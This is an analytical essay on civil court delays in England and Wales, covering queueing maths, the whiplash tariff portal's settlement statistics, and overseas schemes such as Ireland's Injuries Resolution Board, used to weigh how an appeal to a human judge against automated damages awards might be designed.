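Suppose two judges have time for four small claims in a day, and each claim on the list has an even chance of going ahead. If the court lists four, it will hear two on average. If it lists six, it will hear nearly three, but on about one day in nine more than four will be ready and the court will have to send people home. The extra hearings shorten the queue, but some people will have taken a day off work for nothing. The Justice Committee wanted the courts service to reimburse them.

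Some courts seem to overbook far more heavily than this. *Time money and justice the civil court crisis*, a barrister's article in Counsel, describes tens of hours of hearings scheduled before a single judge at 10am, with more at noon and 2pm.

The parties cause some of the delay. Vos said that they nearly always determine the speed of larger claims, and are often not ready for a hearing. A claimant may need another scan or a second opinion. Delay can also be a tactic. A motorcyclist who has lost five months' pay may accept £20,000 now instead of £24,000 next year, so an insurer can save money by waiting. Vos did not say how much of the delay was tactical, and the wide regional differences suggest that the courts cause much of the delay.

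### Too many cases open at once

The order in which a judge works on her cases also affects how long they take. Suppose she has two cases that each need ten days. If she finishes one before starting the other, they end on days 10 and 20, an average of 15. If she alternates between them daily, they end on days 19 and 20, an average of 19.5. Alternating delays the first case by nine days and does not speed up the second. In practice she would also lose time rereading each file when she returned to it.

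Decio Coviello, Andrea Ichino and Nicola Persico found in *The Inefficiency of Worker Time Use* (2015) that Italian labour judges who worked on more trials at once took longer to complete their cases. A lottery assigned the cases, so the judges' workloads were comparable and no judge could pick the easy ones. The economists also allowed for lasting differences between judges, such as ability. The parties appealed no different a share of the slower judges' decisions, so the extra time does not seem to have made those decisions better.

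Limiting the number of cases a judge may have open, the obvious remedy, adds no working hours, and the cases above the limit still have to wait. Romania is planning to regulate its judges' workloads. According to Dima, a think tank there predicts that, without other measures, a new case could wait 52 months for a judge by the end of 2030, but only two months if the courts fill their vacancies. The think tank is promoting its own package of reforms, so its 52-month estimate deserves some caution.

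Judges can also fall behind after the hearing. Legal Futures' *High Court judge reprimanded for judgment delays* (2026) reports that a senior High Court judge was reprimanded for taking up to 13 months to deliver five judgments. In South Africa, 443 of 2,124 outstanding judgments were more than six months old in mid-2026, according to GroundUp's *South Africa* (2026). In the labour courts there, where the number of permanent posts had not risen for 15 years, temporary judges were responsible for 93% of the late judgments. Such delays are unusual in small English claims, which a judge can normally hear and decide in a day.

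### Why a small shortage causes a long wait

A 10% shortage of judges can lengthen waits by far more than 10%. The simplest mathematical model of a queue has one judge, cases that arrive at random and hearings of varying length. If the judge can finish more cases than arrive, then in the long run:

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

The time in the system runs from a case's arrival to the decision. For a judge who can finish ten cases a week, it works out like this:

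| Cases arriving per week | Share of capacity in use | Average time in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 weeks |
| 9 | 90% | 1 week |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 weeks |

The workload rises by a tenth between the second row and the last, and the wait becomes ten times as long. Losing capacity has the same effect. If nine cases arrive each week and sickness cuts the number the judge can decide from 10 to 9.1, the wait goes from one week to ten.

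Human adjudication takes so long because a judge who runs out of work in a quiet week cannot use the spare hours on cases that arrive later. A judge with 10% of her time to spare soon clears the backlog from a busy week, but with only 1% to spare, she usually still has a backlog when the next busy week comes.

The formula gives no result for a court that receives more cases than it can finish, because the queue grows for as long as the imbalance lasts. Employment tribunals are in this position. They received about 56,900 claims between August 2025 and July 2026 and disposed of about 28,100, counting each group of linked claims once, according to monthly figures from the courts service (HMCTS, 2026). The number of open claims rose from 50,495 to 79,336. At that rate of disposal, the tribunals would need almost three years to clear the backlog even if they received no new claims.

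The model leaves out much of what happens in a county court. Several judges share the work, which shortens the wait at any given load, though the wait still rises steeply as they approach full capacity. Urgent cases are heard sooner, and some cases end without a hearing. In July 2026, for instance, 2,663 of the 10,001 small claims mediations ended in a settlement. People may also sue less when they expect a long wait, and more when courts speed up.

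Most importantly, the model assumes every case is ready for trial on the day it arrives. Real parties need time to exchange documents and obtain reports, so even an idle court could not try the motorcyclist's claim a week after issue. The model explains why waits are so sensitive to the number of judges, but it is not a sound basis for predicting how far a 41-week wait would fall if the courts hired more judges.

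### Which stages a machine could shorten

Automated assessment would replace part of the hearing and part of the judgment, which together might take a judge a few hours. It could save far more time by taking some claims out of the queue. As the motorcyclist's claim shows, the time saved depends heavily on what the parties disagree about.

Suppose his doctor can give a firm prognosis after nine months, the report takes another eight weeks and the parties negotiate for twelve. He then waits the median time for a larger claim, the judge decides on the day, and the insurer pays two weeks later. The three columns compare a judge with a machine that values the injury in minutes:

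| Weeks spent on | Judge decides everything | Machine decides, only the sum in dispute | Machine values the injury, judge decides liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery and prognosis | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| Medical report | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Negotiation | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Issue to hearing | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| Payment | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 117 | 61 | 117 |

With a judge, the claim takes two and a quarter years, so Vos's figure of two years is realistic for a larger claim that goes to trial. If the insurer admits that its driver was to blame and disputes only the amount, automated assessment cuts this to about 14 months, which is a big improvement but still far longer than minutes. If the insurer denies liability, the motorcyclist gains almost nothing, because he still has to wait for a judge to decide who caused the collision.

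Automated assessment might also shorten negotiation, since both sides would bargain around its figure and some would settle within days. It could spare claimants a long wait for judgment, at least where the judge has only the amount of damages left to decide.

Automated assessment cannot make an injured leg heal faster. A machine could value the injury early, from a forecast, but if the leg then failed to heal, the award would be too low. A judge who ruled that early would run the same risk, so claimants' lawyers wait for a prognosis. A doctor must also still examine the patient for the medical report. Where the insurer accepts liability, a court can already order it to pay part of the damages in advance, which helps the claimant pay for rent and physiotherapy.

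Automated assessment could also shorten the wait for other litigants. Suppose a judge who can decide ten cases a week receives an average of 9.9, and a machine takes over one in twenty of them. In the simple model, the average time the remaining cases take falls from ten weeks to 1.7. The machine's share might well be larger. In the last three months of 2025, damages claims made up 5% of new claims but about 23% of those that defendants contested (15,000 of 65,000). The Ministry of Justice's bulletin does not show how many of those disputes were only about the sum. Appeals to a judge would use up some of the time saved, and quicker decisions might attract claimants who would otherwise have settled or given up.

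Nearly all of the motorcyclist's gain comes from skipping the queue. If a human judge could hear him four weeks after issue, the total would fall to 65 weeks, only four more than with the machine. A court with enough judges would therefore be almost as fast. But a thousand extra claims would hardly slow the machine down, whereas the court would need more judges, and in London and the south-east it has struggled for years to find them.

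## What happened to speed when tariffs and online schemes were introduced

On 31 May 2021, England and Wales replaced much of the judge's valuation of minor road injuries with a table, the whiplash tariff. Since then, most people whose road injuries are worth less than £5,000 have claimed through an online portal, Official Injury Claim. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, an insurance industry body, built the portal for the Ministry of Justice and designed it for people to use without a lawyer.

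People, not an automated judge, settle claims in the portal. The tariff fixes the sum for whiplash once the parties agree how long the injury lasted, but the other driver's insurer decides whether to admit liability and a doctor writes the medical report. The two sides bargain over everything the tariff does not cover, and if they cannot agree, the claimant has to go to court. The portal is therefore evidence of whether claims move quickly once a published table supplies a large part of the award, which is a narrower question than the one Vos's proposal raises.

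### A year from claim to settlement

In April to June 2026, claims took an average of 367 days from submission to settlement, according to Official Injury Claim's *Claims data* (2026). The average was about 170 days for claimants without a lawyer and about 400 for those with one. Looking up a tariff sum takes a few seconds, so almost all of that time is spent on other parts of the claim.

Waiting for claimants to recover explains less of the delay than one might expect. Among settlements for whiplash alone, without an uplift, 64% were for injuries lasting no more than six months and 87% for injuries lasting no more than nine. Recovery begins on the day of the accident, before the claimant submits a claim. If the doctors' forecasts were right, many of these people had been well for months when they settled.

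The largest group of unfinished claims is at the medical stage, waiting for someone to arrange an examination or upload the report. At the end of June 2026, 120,077 claims were at this stage. Of these, 70,526 were dormant, meaning nobody had moved them on for a long time. The dormant claims had been there for an average of 595 days. In another 48,690 claims, the insurer had denied liability and the claimant had not decided what to do next.

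Some of these 70,000 claimants have probably recovered and lost interest, and are no longer waiting for a doctor's appointment. The portal closes a claim three years and three months after the accident if nobody has started court proceedings, so an abandoned claim can stay open for years.

A deadline can move a claim along without a judge if the rules attach a consequence to missing it. The minutes of the Ministry of Justice's *Official Injury Claim (OIC) Advisory Group meeting* (2026) describe one that applies when a medical report ignores the defendant's version of events. The insurer has 20 days to admit or deny that the accident caused the injury, and if it doesn't respond, it is treated as having admitted it. Such deadlines could save claimants more time than a faster calculation of damages. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Official Injury Claim (OIC) Advisory Group meeting* (2025),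 the portal also now automatically closes claims after 60 days of inactivity when the claimant has asked to withdraw, but this only tidies the statistics and doesn't compensate anyone.

### Injuries outside the table

The tariff fully covered only 26.5% of the claims submitted from April to June 2026. Another 69.5% involved mixed injuries, up from 61% in the portal's first three months.

Insurers are concerned about this growth because the tariff pays so little for a short-lived neck injury that adding a sore knee can multiply the award. Legal Futures' *Average settlement time in whiplash portal shoots up to 609 days* reports a more innocent explanation from Stuart Hancock of Carpenters, the law firm with the most claims on the portal. He says the claim form asks about injuries such as knee, jaw or wrist pain because earlier consultation identified them as common in road accidents. Both explanations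 may be partly right.

Mixed injuries caused delay at first because, for almost three years, nobody knew how to combine the tariff sum with the ordinary award. According to the Ministry of Justice's 2024 review of the tariff, insurers generally offered the tariff plus a token amount, claimants asked for much more, and many claims stalled until the Supreme Court ruled in *Hassam v Rabot*. The people who gave evidence to the review expected settlements to speed up after the ruling.

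The average time for represented claimants has instead risen, from 297 days in the financial year 2023/24, most of which came before the ruling, to about 400 now. The ruling released old claims that would have pushed the average up when they settled, so the rise does not prove that the ruling failed. But Hancock, whose firm represents claimants, says that insurers still do not apply the ruling properly and routinely offer less than the correct tariff sum, which forces the firm to sue. Insurers, in turn, complain that claimants' lawyers hold back medical reports.

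The tariff's exceptions create further disputes. In April to June 2026, about a quarter of claimants asked for the uplift for exceptional injuries or circumstances, but only 1.7% of settlements since the portal opened have included one. Claimants and insurers also disagree about whether a psychological injury is "minor", and some claimants get a second medical report to settle the point.

Over the same three months, 5,654 claims left the portal for court, 16% more than a year earlier, although people submitted 6% fewer claims. Ministry of Justice statisticians think the reforms have helped reduce the overall number of road-accident claims reaching court. Both can be true if far fewer people claim but those who do are more likely to end up in a dispute. A claimant who goes to court must then wait in the county court's queue, after the time already spent in the portal.

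A machine that valued a mixed injury as a whole would remove the argument about overlap, which the tariff created and cannot resolve. To estimate how much time this would save, one could compare tariff-only claims with mixed claims in which the injuries lasted equally long and the insurer admitted liability. If the tariff-only claims settled months sooner, Vos's proposal would have good support. If they took nearly as long, the delay would come from the medical reports and the parties' conduct, which a valuation machine would not change.

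### From 45 days to more than a year

The 436 claims that settled in the OIC portal's first three months took 45 days on average, according to Legal Futures' *More than 90% of OIC claims brought by lawyers*. That average is a poor guide to the portal's speed, because those settlements were a small share of the 45,718 claims made and almost all involved claimants without lawyers. The portal had also existed for only 92 days, so no claim could have taken longer than that.

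The average then rose every quarter, as New Law Journal's *Whiplash settlements at slow pace* (2023) reports:

| Quarter of the portal's operation | Average days to settle |
|---|---|
| First | 45 |
| Second | 85 |
| Third | 139 |
| Fourth | 175 |
| Fifth | 208 |
| Sixth, to December 2022 | 227 |

The portal's operators said the rise in average settlement time was to be expected, because people with more complex injuries and longer recoveries were starting to settle. They were right that this average rises in a new portal even if nothing gets slower. If a portal receives 100 claims at the start of every month, and half settle in two months and half in 14, every settlement in the first 14 months will have taken two months. From the 15th month, the portal settles 50 quick claims and 50 slow ones each month, so the average for each month's settlements rises to eight months, even though claims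 take no longer than before.

Critics and supporters began arguing about the portal's speed while it was still new. Insurance Times' *The portal has performed ’far below even the most pessimistic expectation’* reports that only 17.3% of the 351,409 claims the portal had received were settled. More than a third of those settlements came in the latest reporting period.

By 2023/24 this effect should have been weaker, yet the average time has kept rising for both groups. It rose from 129 days to about 170 for unrepresented claimants and from 297 to about 400 for represented claimants, both increases of roughly a third. Some of the slowdown may therefore be real, but people are still settling very old claims, so the figures are not enough to tell how much.

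Even now the average covers only a minority of claims. By the end of June 2026 people had submitted 1,324,098 claims, and 35% had settled and closed. Another 31% had left the portal for other reasons, such as withdrawal or a court case. Nearly all the rest, about 428,000, were still open with no settlement. A better measure would track all claims submitted in the same month, including those still unfinished, and count the days until half had settled. Any trial of machine-made awards should report this measure from the start. Otherwise the first results will look as good as the portal's 45 days, because they too will leave out unfinished claims.

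The portal's figures also include no settlement times from before it opened in May 2021, so they cannot show whether the tariff made claims faster or slower to settle.

Old files can distort the average upward. In June 2025 the average settlement time for represented claimants jumped from 385 days to 609, according to Official Injury Claim's *Claims Data* (2025). The operators had asked law firms to deal with claims in which the claimant had accepted an offer but the lawyer had not yet reviewed the part covering fees, and the firms cleared many of them at once. The Legal Futures headline gave 609 days as the average for every claim, but unrepresented claimants took an average of 198 days that month, and the overall average, weighted by the number of settlements, was about 570.

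A rough calculation gives the age of the cleared files. Official Injury Claim's *Claims data* (2026) for January to March revised the June figure to 612 days and reported 9,388 represented settlements that month, compared with 7,144 in May. If 7,144 of the June claims took an average of 385 days, as in May, the other 2,244 took an average of 1,335 days, or more than three and a half years. Most of those claimants would have entered the portal in its first year. In July the average fell back to 399 days, so June's figure was no guide to how long a new claimant would wait. The long delays were real, but the statistics did not include them until the lawyers closed the files.

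### Why claimants without lawyers settle sooner

Represented claimants take about 225 days longer than unrepresented ones. It is tempting to conclude that lawyers add seven months to a claim, but the two groups differ in other ways. Unless otherwise marked, these figures are for April to June 2026:

| | Without a lawyer | With a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims submitted | 7,184 | 49,628 |
| Liability denied by the insurer | 7% | 17% |
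| Causation disputed by the insurer | 3% | 6% |
| Average tariff payment, since 2021 | £750 | £748 |
| Average payment for other injuries, since 2021 | £1,079 | £1,073 |
| Claims at the medical stage, end of June | 9,837 | 110,240 |
| Share of those that were dormant | 67% | 58% |

The Ministry of Justice's review found that represented claimants took much longer to disclose their medical evidence. The Ministry accepted that they can have good reasons for the delay, including the right to wait until they have recovered.

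Judging by the payments, represented claimants who settled did not seem to have worse injuries than unrepresented ones. The tariff rises steeply with duration, so a group whose injuries lasted much longer would have a higher average tariff payment, but the two averages are only £2 apart. Represented claimants were also no more likely to be paid for an injury outside the tariff. For every 100 settlements with a tariff payment in each group, 42 represented claimants and 45 unrepresented ones received something for another injury.

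The disputes about fault are a more promising explanation. Insurers deny liability more than twice as often when the claimant has a lawyer. People may handle straightforward claims alone and look for help when they face a denial. Insurers may also contact some unrepresented claimants first. Carpenters estimated in the portal's early days that between half and two-thirds of unrepresented claimants had come through schemes in which the other driver's insurer approaches the injured person directly, according to Legal Futures' *OIC*. An insurer that invites someone to claim has usually decided to pay. The estimate is old, and Carpenters competes with insurers for these clients, but if it is right, the schemes would account for both the speed and the low rate of denial.

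Having no lawyer does not always save time, because a solicitor could explain the tariff to a claimant in one phone call. At the same event, the claims director of Sabre Insurance said that unrepresented claimants often refused to accept that the tariff applied to them, and that dealing with this took a lot of his company's resources.

Paperwork may explain another part of the gap. At the end of June, 19,591 represented claimants and 572 unrepresented ones had settled but not confirmed in the portal that the claim was complete. At each group's rate of settlement, that is about 82 days' worth of claims for represented claimants and 16 for unrepresented ones. If the portal counts time until the file closes, as it did for the claims cleared in June 2025, slow administration could explain up to 66 of the 225 days, and claimants may already have their money before the file closes.

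The 170-day average also leaves out unrepresented people who never finish their claims, so the portal may be useless to some people even if it is quick for those who can handle it. Two-thirds of unrepresented claims at the medical stage are dormant, a higher share than among represented claimants. CILEX, a professional body for lawyers, told MPs in 2023 that people without a lawyer often cannot put together the evidence they need.

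To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare both kinds of claim against the same insurer, for the same injury and with liability admitted. I expect the gap would shrink a good deal.

### Half as many claims

Insurers and others who pay compensation notified the government of 57% fewer motor injury claims in 2025 than in 2019 (282,428, down from 653,983), according to Legal Futures' *Motor injury claims and OIC activity fall to new low*. New claims on the portal fell from a peak of 298,640 in 2022 to 241,913 in 2025. In its 2024 review, the Ministry of Justice put the fall in claims since before the reforms at around 45%, after allowing for larger claims that go through a different portal.

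Ministers wanted fewer claims, but the aims stated in the Ministry of Justice's *Post-implementation review of the Whiplash Reform Programme* also include maintaining access to justice. If many of the claims no longer being made were false or exaggerated, the reforms have worked as intended.

Claimants' representatives think genuine victims are giving up. Matthew Maxwell Scott, of the Association of Consumer Support Organisations, argues that the roads have not become notably safer but claiming has become far harder. The Law Society's *Whiplash reforms have impacted access to justice* makes a similar complaint and points out that 89% of claimants have used a professional representative in a system meant for people without one. Since the insurer does not pay the lawyer's costs in these small claims, claimants pay the fee out of their damages. If a lawyer kept a quarter of a £565 award, the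 claimant would have £424 left after a year's wait.

The total number of claims cannot show which view is right, because it falls whether the people put off claiming are fraudsters or real victims. The 2024 review did not address this question and expressly left the reforms' overall success to a later study, which the ministry said in April 2026 it hoped to publish that summer.

Between 2019 and 2025, claims against employers fell by 49% and public liability claims, such as those for falls in shops, fell by 23%, although the whiplash tariff applies to neither. If motor claims had fallen by 23%, there would have been about 221,000 more of them in 2025, but only 49,000 more if they had fallen by 49%. The reforms' share of the decline in motor claims could therefore be large or quite small. The comparison is rough, because home working may have reduced accidents at work, and the government also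 raised the small claims limit for both these other types of claim in 2022.

The review compared medical reports from 2019/20 and 2023/24 and found almost the same mix of recovery times, with no band's share changing by more than three percentage points. Claims for injuries of all lengths therefore seem to have fallen about equally. The tariff cut awards for the shortest injuries by the largest percentage, so if lower awards were the main cause, one would expect short claims to have fallen fastest, whether the people making them were dishonest or simply decided that £240 was not worth the trouble. The loss of legal costs would reduce claims of all lengths, since it affects a claimant with 12 months of pain as well as one with two. This slightly favours the claimants' side, but the ban on settling without medical evidence could also have discouraged false claims of every length.

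The fall in claims makes speed harder to judge. If the reforms mostly removed false claims, the remaining ones should settle faster because insurers have fewer doubtful cases to investigate, but it isn't clear that they have. If the reforms mostly removed genuine claims, the average settlement time leaves out the people for whom the system works worst.

### Online claims in China and British Columbia

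Two schemes abroad connect the online process more closely to a decision. One is China's online platform for road-traffic claims, which combines a compensation calculator with mediation and access to the courts. The calculator gives both sides the same figure before they start to negotiate, and it covers more of the award than a whiplash tariff does. Someone still has to supply the facts it uses, and a judge decides if the parties cannot agree.

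British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, in Canada, handles small civil disputes online, including some over road accidents. It encourages the parties to settle, and if they don't, a human member of the tribunal decides the case. An English claimant who fails to settle has to leave the portal and start again in the county court. The Canadian design could therefore save time without automating the valuation, provided the tribunal has enough members to keep up with its cases.

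The speed of either scheme can be compared with the portal's 367 days only if it is measured from the injured person's first claim to settlement or a decision. Chinese courts report their own figures for the platform, and a court that measured from the start of mediation would leave out the earlier months of treatment and medical reports. The portal would also look much faster if measured that way, because claimants who are still waiting for a doctor have not begun to negotiate.

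## How a right of appeal to a human can be built

An appeal returns some of the machine's work to the judges, so its rules affect how much time the machine saves. They also affect which mistakes the judges correct, since a judge sees only the awards that somebody challenges. Anyone who drafts a right of appeal has six choices to make:

| Choice | Cost | Error correction | Willingness to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
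| Rehearing or review for error | A rehearing takes longer | A rehearing can correct any wrong sum, but adds the judge's own noise | Higher with a rehearing |
| As of right or by permission | Permission replaces many hearings with short decisions on paper | With permission, judges may turn away good appeals that the appellant explained badly | Lower with permission |
| Payment now or after the appeal | Early payment may be hard to recover | Little direct effect | With early payment, higher for claimants and lower for insurers |
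| Who bears the legal costs | Penalties for losing reduce the number of hearings | Penalties leave more small errors in place | Lower with penalties |
| Whether the judge sees the machine's figure | Seeing it saves time | Hiding it helps the judge to disagree | Probably higher if the judge does not see it |
| Whether the appeal can lower the award | One-way appeals bring more hearings | One-way appeals correct errors in one direction only | Higher if the appellant cannot lose |

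### What the judge has to decide

Suppose a machine awards the motorcyclist £18,000 for his broken leg. A judge rehearing the case would value the injury afresh, while a judge reviewing the award for error would have to find a mistake before changing it, such as a wrong recovery time or an injury placed in the wrong bracket.

Mistakes are easier to show in a rule-based calculation than in a learned assessment, which a claimant cannot retrace. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019), in *Designing for Contestation*, describe how teachers in Houston, Texas, lost their jobs partly because of a statistical score. The company that designed the system treated its code as a trade secret, and the teachers persuaded a court that they had no meaningful way to challenge the result. But publishing a language model's code would not help the motorcyclist much. The drafters could instead define an error as a figure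 outside the range of awards in comparable cases, although the two sides would then argue about which cases are comparable.

A rehearing avoids that argument, but it replaces the machine's figure with a judge's even when the machine was closer. As a compromise, the judge could value the injury afresh but change the award only if her figure differs from the machine's by more than, say, 20%, which is £3,600 here. Suppose judges are right on average and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £2,500. Only 15% of appeals would then change the award if the machine's £18,000 was correct, compared with 71% if it was £5,000 too low. The rule would protect most correct awards from judges' errors but would leave more than a quarter of these large machine errors in place.

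### Permission, risk and payment

Under a permission rule, a judge reads a short application and allows a hearing only if the appeal has a reasonable chance of success. The application has to explain what is wrong with the award, which is easy for an insurer's solicitor but hard for a claimant who knows only that £18,000 seems low. As a result, judges refuse badly explained appeals along with weak ones.

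If the motorcyclist can appeal without risking a lower award, he has a reason to do so even when the machine's figure is right. Half the judges would give him more, and he would keep the machine's figure if the judge would have given him less. If judges' awards have a standard deviation of £2,500, a free appeal is worth £2,500/√(2π), or about £1,000, to him on average. If the judge can also lower the award, his expected gain disappears. Drafters who worry that this will deter underpaid claimants could let the award fall only when the insurer has also appealed.

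The next choice is how much the insurer must pay while the appeal is pending. If it must pay the whole £24,000 award at once, it cannot use an appeal to delay payment, and the motorcyclist can pay his rent while he argues for more. But if the judge later cuts the award to £20,000, the motorcyclist may already have spent the difference. A safer rule would make the insurer immediately pay whatever it does not dispute. If it argues for £20,000, it pays that now and the appeal concerns only the remaining £4,000.

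Legal costs probably have the largest effect on who appeals. Suppose an appeal costs each claimant £1,000 and the insurer £3,000. One claimant thinks the machine underpaid him by £4,000 and another thinks it underpaid her by £400. This is how confident of success each of them must be before an appeal is worth the money:

| Cost rule | £4,000 in dispute | £400 in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs | 25% | Never worthwhile |
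| The loser pays both sides' costs | 50% | 91% |
| The insurer pays both sides' costs if the claimant wins, and otherwise each side pays its own | 20% | 71% |

The loser-pays rule discourages speculative appeals over large sums, but it also discourages the second claimant unless she is almost certain to win.

### Ireland's assessments without a hearing

Ireland has run a scheme much like Vos's proposal for two decades, except that human assessors produce the first figure. Someone injured in an accident must normally apply to a state body, the Injuries Resolution Board, before suing. The defendant can refuse to let the board value the claim, but a defendant who does not reply is treated as consenting. Consent is not an admission of liability.

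The board can also decline unsuitable claims. Under the governing statute, in the Law Reform Commission's updated text of the *Personal Injuries Assessment Board Act 2003* (2003), it can do so when there are too few past awards or settlements for comparison, when several injuries interact in complicated ways, or when a valuation on paper might not respect the claimant's dignity, as in an assault case. These exclusions would also suit automated assessment, because a model is also less reliable when data are sparse or injuries overlap. But most new claims on the English whiplash portal involve mixed injuries, so an English scheme that excluded them all would assess only a minority of claims.

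The assessors decide from the documents and hold no hearing (Legal Guide, *Injuries Board Assessment II*). The original statute gives the claimant 28 days to respond to the figure and the defendant 21 (Irish Statute Book, *Personal Injuries Assessment Board Act 2003*). The figure binds them only if both accept it (law firm Dillon Eustace, *High Court refuses request to reject a formally accepted PIAB assessment*). If either side refuses, the claimant can sue and a court values the injury for itself.

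The Law Society of Ireland's *Personal injuries ‘stable’ in 2025, says IRB* (2026) reports that the board recorded a consent rate of 69% and an acceptance rate of 47% in 2025. Multiplying the two suggests that about 32% of claims end in a binding assessment. This is close to the long-run result. The Irish Times' *More than €4bn awarded for personal injuries by independent State body* (2025) reports that 179,000 of 535,000 applications over 20 years led to compensation.

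Very few refusals lead to a trial, even though more than half of assessments are refused. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reports that insurers settle most refused claims and that courts set the award in only 2–4% of all injury cases. In motor claims that concluded in 2023, 35% of claimants settled after starting a lawsuit and only 2% received an award from a judge, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Private Motor Insurance Report 6*. Most people who refuse an assessment therefore use the right to a judge to resume negotiations.

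Negotiating this way is expensive. The Irish Times' *Over 70% of employers and public liability injury claims settle through litigation* (2025) gives average compensation in 2024 as €25,484 through the board and €25,934 through litigation. Average legal fees were €694 and €25,055 respectively, so the extra €450 in compensation came with an extra €24,361 in fees. The two groups of claims differ, and the board may have undervalued some of the cases that were litigated, but harder cases are unlikely to explain a 36-fold difference in fees.

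Litigation is also slow. According to the Central Bank of Ireland (2025), motor injury claims settled in 2024 took an average of 1.8 years when the parties dealt directly, 2.7 years through the board and 5 years through litigation. Contested liability and slow recoveries explain some of the gap. But 2.7 years is a long time for a procedure without a hearing, and replacing the assessors with a machine would save only the time they spend on valuation.

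Ireland tries to discourage refusals with a cost penalty. If the defendant accepts the assessment and the claimant refuses it, the claimant must obtain more than the assessed sum to recover legal costs. A claimant who doesn't may also have to pay some of the defendant's costs. According to the Law Reform Commission's text, the legislature extended this rule in February 2023 to claimants who settle their lawsuits. Before then, a claimant could refuse €15,000, sue, settle for €15,000 and avoid the penalty.

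The tougher rule has not noticeably increased acceptance. The rate was 48% in 2023 and 50% in 2024, according to Irish Legal News' *Half of all awards by Injuries Resolution Board now accepted*, and fell to 47% in 2025. Across motor claims from 2019 to 2024, the parties accepted about 17,000 of 37,000 assessments, or 46%, according to the Irish Examiner's *Value of motor liability awards made through Injuries Resolution Board down*. Other changes may have hidden the rule's effect. The board thinks uncertainty about revised guidelines may have lowered the 2025 rate. The penalty also does not apply when the defendant refuses the assessment.

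American court-annexed arbitration has a similar structure. Some courts send smaller civil claims to an arbitrator before trial, and either side can reject the award and demand a fresh trial. In some states, a party who demands a trial and gets no better result must pay the other side's costs. In Washington State, that party must also pay the other side's lawyers' fees, which makes a speculative demand for trial much riskier.

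### How many appeals the judges can hear

Suppose 15% of 10,000 defended claims now reach trial, so judges hold 1,500 hearings. (In the county court in 2025, 54,000 trials against 279,000 contested claims of all kinds comes to 19%.) If a machine decides all 10,000 claims and the parties take 20% of its awards to a full rehearing, judges hold 2,000 hearings, a third more than before. The machine saves judicial time only if the appeal rate stays below this figure:

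break-even appeal rate = share of claims that now reach trial × (hours per trial / hours per appeal)

If a trial and an appeal both take five hours, the break-even rate is 15%. If the appeal concerns only the sum and takes two hours, the rate rises to 15% × 5/2, or 37.5%. The design of the appeal can therefore matter more than the number of people who appeal:

| Arrangement for 10,000 claims | Hours of judges' time |
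|---|---|
| 1,500 trials of five hours | 7,500 |
| 2,000 full rehearings of five hours | 10,000 |
| 2,000 rehearings of two hours, on the sum alone | 4,000 |
| 2,000 half-hour reviews on paper, then 204 full rehearings | 2,020 |

The last row uses a rate from workers' compensation in Queensland, Australia, where 10.2% of reviews go on to an appeal, according to WorkSafe Queensland's *Dispute resolution services*. Most disputes there are not about the value of pain, and English claimants might go on to appeal more often. Even if half of them did, the total would be 6,000 hours, still less than today.

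Reviews on paper can also be quick. In California, an outside organisation reviews insurers' refusals to pay for injured workers' treatment. It issued 152,351 decisions in 2025, on average six to seven days after receiving all the medical records, according to Insurance Journal (2026). That average does not include the time needed to collect the records.

Disputes about liability reduce the amount of judges' time the machine can save. If 600 of the 1,500 trials also have to decide who caused the accident, judges must still hold them, which takes 3,000 hours. The machine can then save at most 4,500 hours, and the break-even rate for two-hour appeals falls from 37.5% to 22.5%. At an appeal rate of 20%, it would save only 500 hours. Extra claims also reduce the saving. If quick awards attracted another 3,000 claimants, five-hour appeals would take less time than the original 1,500 trials only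 if fewer than 11.5% of awards were appealed.

Settlements, by contrast, reduce the number of hearings. Only about one Irish motor lawsuit in 19 ended with a judge's award in 2023. If appeals from the machine settled as often, judges would hold only about 540 hearings even if the parties refused all 10,000 awards. But lawyers would have as much work as they do in Ireland. A government that counted only hearings would consider this a success, even though claimants would wait years and pay for the negotiations.

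Cost rules work by changing the appeal rate. A penalty that deterred a quarter of appellants would lower the rate from 20% to 15%, the point at which full rehearings break even. But the number of hearings would fall by the same amount whether the people deterred had hopeless appeals or had lost £400 to a mistake.

### Putting the human before the award

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) is a state insurer that covers accidental injuries regardless of fault. Its software can accept a claim or refer it to staff, but only a person can decline it. According to ACC's *How we assess claims*, each injury has a score, based on 12 million past claims, for the probability that a member of staff would accept it. ACC's *Claims approval technical summary* describes statistical models that work alongside rules for identifying special categories, such as dental claims and treatment injuries.

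ACC accepted 99% of new claims in 2025, and 65% within a minute, according to its *Injury claim statistics*. Complicated claims took 39 days on average. This arrangement largely avoids the need to appeal against the software, since claimants do not appeal against an acceptance.

ACC's approach is hard to copy for damages. ACC pays from its own fund, so no opposing party objects when it accepts a doubtful claim. In a lawsuit, the defendant pays for any increase in the award and may want a judge too. A court could let the machine approve any claim at or below its own estimate and send the others to a judge. But claimants' lawyers would soon learn to ask for slightly less than the estimate, whatever the injury was worth.

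The New Zealand safeguard also covers only the decision to accept a new injury. Libatique reports in *ACC faces scrutiny over long-term exits and AI use* that ACC uses AI to help choose which long-term claimants' cases staff should review. A person may still make the final decision to end payments, but the software has influenced whose payments come up for review.

A human can also sign off on each award before it is issued, as with the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator for construction disputes. The parties pay for the human arbitrator's time, so the checking does not take judges away from other cases. In a public court, signing off 10,000 draft awards at an hour each would take 10,000 hours, more than the 1,500 trials take now. To take no more time than those trials, judges would have to finish each file in 45 minutes.

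Parties still need a remedy after sign-off. Vos expects machine-made arbitration to go wrong at some point, and suggests that a party might then ask an English court to set the award aside for a serious irregularity. That would be a challenge to how the award was made, so it would not help a builder who simply thought the sum was £10,000 too low.

### When the judge has seen the machine's figure

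A judge who reads the machine's award before hearing an appeal may set a figure too close to it. In the anchoring experiments, irrelevant numbers such as a sum from a television show shifted judges' valuations, and the machine's figure looks far more relevant.

Lack of time makes independent judgement harder. Vos (2024), in *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, asked how a judge could check a machine's reasoning without doing work that might take days or weeks. Marc Clément, a French administrative judge, had told a conference that rules against automated decisions can be avoided by having a machine "advise" the official who formally decides. Vos said that someone could satisfy such rules by signing off a schedule of many decisions prepared by a machine.

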